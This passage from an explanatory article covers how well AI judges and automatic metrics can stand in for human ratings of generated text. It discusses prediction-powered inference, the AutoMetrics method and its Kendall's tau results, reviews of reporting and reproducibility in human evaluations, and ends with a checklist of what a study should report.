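| 0.9 | 357 | 369 |
| 0.8 | 217 | 236 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 129 |
| 0.2 | 65 | 104 |

With a correlation of 0.2, the simple formula is worse than ignoring the judge, and the weighted one gains only four ratings. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) give a rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*. When there are many more automatic scores than human ratings, the fraction of human ratings saved is about the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.7 saves about half.

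To compare two systems, researchers apply the same method to the difference between the systems' scores on each item. The relevant correlation is then between the human difference and the metric's difference, which can be much lower than the correlation between the scores themselves. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* tested the method on the WMT ratings. Confidence intervals based only on GEMBA, an AI judge for translation, contained the true difference about 30% of the time instead of 95%. With the correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human ratings alone. The trained metric MetricX narrowed the intervals much more than BLEU did.

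The savings in other studies vary as the rule predicts. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) narrowed the intervals for two question-answering systems to 78% and 71% of their usual width, which would otherwise take 1.6 and 2 times as many human ratings. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), AI preferences were only weakly correlated with human ones, and the standard weighted method gained very little.

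Arawjo considers an automatic judge worth using if its squared correlation with human ratings is at least 0.4, and not worth using if it is below 0.2. People should rate at least 30 randomly chosen items per system. Researchers should not use those items to adjust the judge's instructions, because the judge would then look more accurate than it is.

In the essay example, the correction removed the false finding (p = 0.31). But because the squared correlation was only 0.42, it made the 30 human ratings per topic no more informative than 47 would have been without it. Testing those 30 ratings alone would also have avoided the false finding.

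### Fitting a metric to 80 ratings

Developers of a new kind of application often have no validated metric. *AutoMetrics*, which Ryan, Zhang and colleagues published in December 2025, builds one from fewer than 100 human ratings. A language model first writes 17 candidate judges, each with its own criteria or instructions. The program adds suitable metrics from a bank of 48 existing ones, scores the rated examples with all the candidates and uses a regression to keep the five that best predict the ratings. The new metric is a weighted sum of those five.

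The table gives Kendall's tau with human ratings on five tasks, with the open model Qwen3-32B as the judge. The plain judge received the instructions written for the human raters.

| What people rated | AutoMetrics | Plain AI judge | Best existing metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.316 | 0.294 | 0.246 |
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 0.342 | 0.334 | 0.327 |
| Product descriptions | 0.382 | 0.272 | 0.193 |
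| Code edits | 0.145 | 0.025 | 0.138 |
| Travel plans | 0.365 | 0.276 | 0.074 |

AutoMetrics did best on every task, although its lead for chatbot answers was within the margin of error. On the three collections large enough to test, accuracy stopped improving after about 80 rated examples.

Even the best of these correlations is modest. For roughly bell-shaped data, a tau of 0.38 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.56. With the weighted formula above, such a metric would make 100 human ratings as informative as about 140. With the metric for code edits, the figure would be about 105. AutoMetrics does better at catching faults. When Ryan and colleagues had a language model deliberately worsen outputs, the score fell in 81% to 98% of cases.

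The method also depends heavily on the language model and the number of examples. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the correlation for travel plans was −0.034, no better than chance. Only 37 examples were available to fit that metric, and a regression with so many candidates and so few examples can fit coincidences. Ryan and colleagues found that a metric built with one language model performs worse with another, so developers have to refit it when they change models. They also advise having experts check which criteria the program selected.

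### What reviews and replications found

Validating a metric depends on human ratings, and many published studies describe theirs poorly. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* examined rating-scale experiments in papers from EMNLP 2019, a leading language technology conference. For 34% of the experiments, the paper did not give the number of ratings per item, and for 28% it did not give the number of raters. Most were small, with 57% collecting three ratings per item and 69% using 100 items or fewer.

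*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites a 2021 survey which found that only 23% of papers on generated text tested their human ratings for statistically significant differences, and 13% stated a hypothesis. Nagy and colleagues found similar gaps in gesture research.

Researchers also lack standard names for the qualities that raters judge. In 2020, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues reviewed 165 papers on generated text and counted more than 200 terms for these qualities, with several terms for some of them. "Fluency" might mean correct grammar in one paper and ease of reading in another, so two studies' fluency scores may not measure the same thing.

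Missing details make studies hard to repeat. Belz, Thomson and colleagues estimated in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (2023) that outsiders could repeat about 5% of human evaluations in language research from the published information, and about 20% with help from the original researchers. Their project, ReproHum, organises laboratories to repeat earlier studies.

Some of these replications support the original findings. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) repeated a study of a program that detects missing or added content in translations. It covered English–German but not English–Chinese, because skilled annotators were available only for English–German. The results broadly confirmed the original conclusions, but some scores differed significantly even though the original researchers had documented their work well. *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024), which repeated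 a study of fact-check explanations, also supported the original's main conclusions.

*A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists a less successful replication, in which a program that simplifies sentences got worse results on both human scores. One of its two automatic scores also fell, so the change may not have been due to the raters alone.

*ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) names several likely causes of poor repeatability, including too few raters, raters without the right skills and noisy rating scales.

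### What a study should report

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) is a form for recording how researchers ran a human evaluation. Its questions and Arawjo's checklist for AI judges overlap with the advice for speech, and together they suggest a short list:

- the claim, the smallest difference that would matter and the calculation behind the sample size
- the number of raters, items, ratings per item and ratings per rater
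- who the raters were, how the researchers recruited, trained and paid them, and whom they excluded
- the exact question, the definition of the quality and every label on the scale
- how the researchers chose the inputs and outputs, and what raters saw or heard at the same time
- the statistical test, the confidence intervals, and the treatment of ties and of repeated ratings by one person
- for any AI judge, the model version, the full instructions, how the researchers sampled the human-rated items, and the squared correlation with people on them
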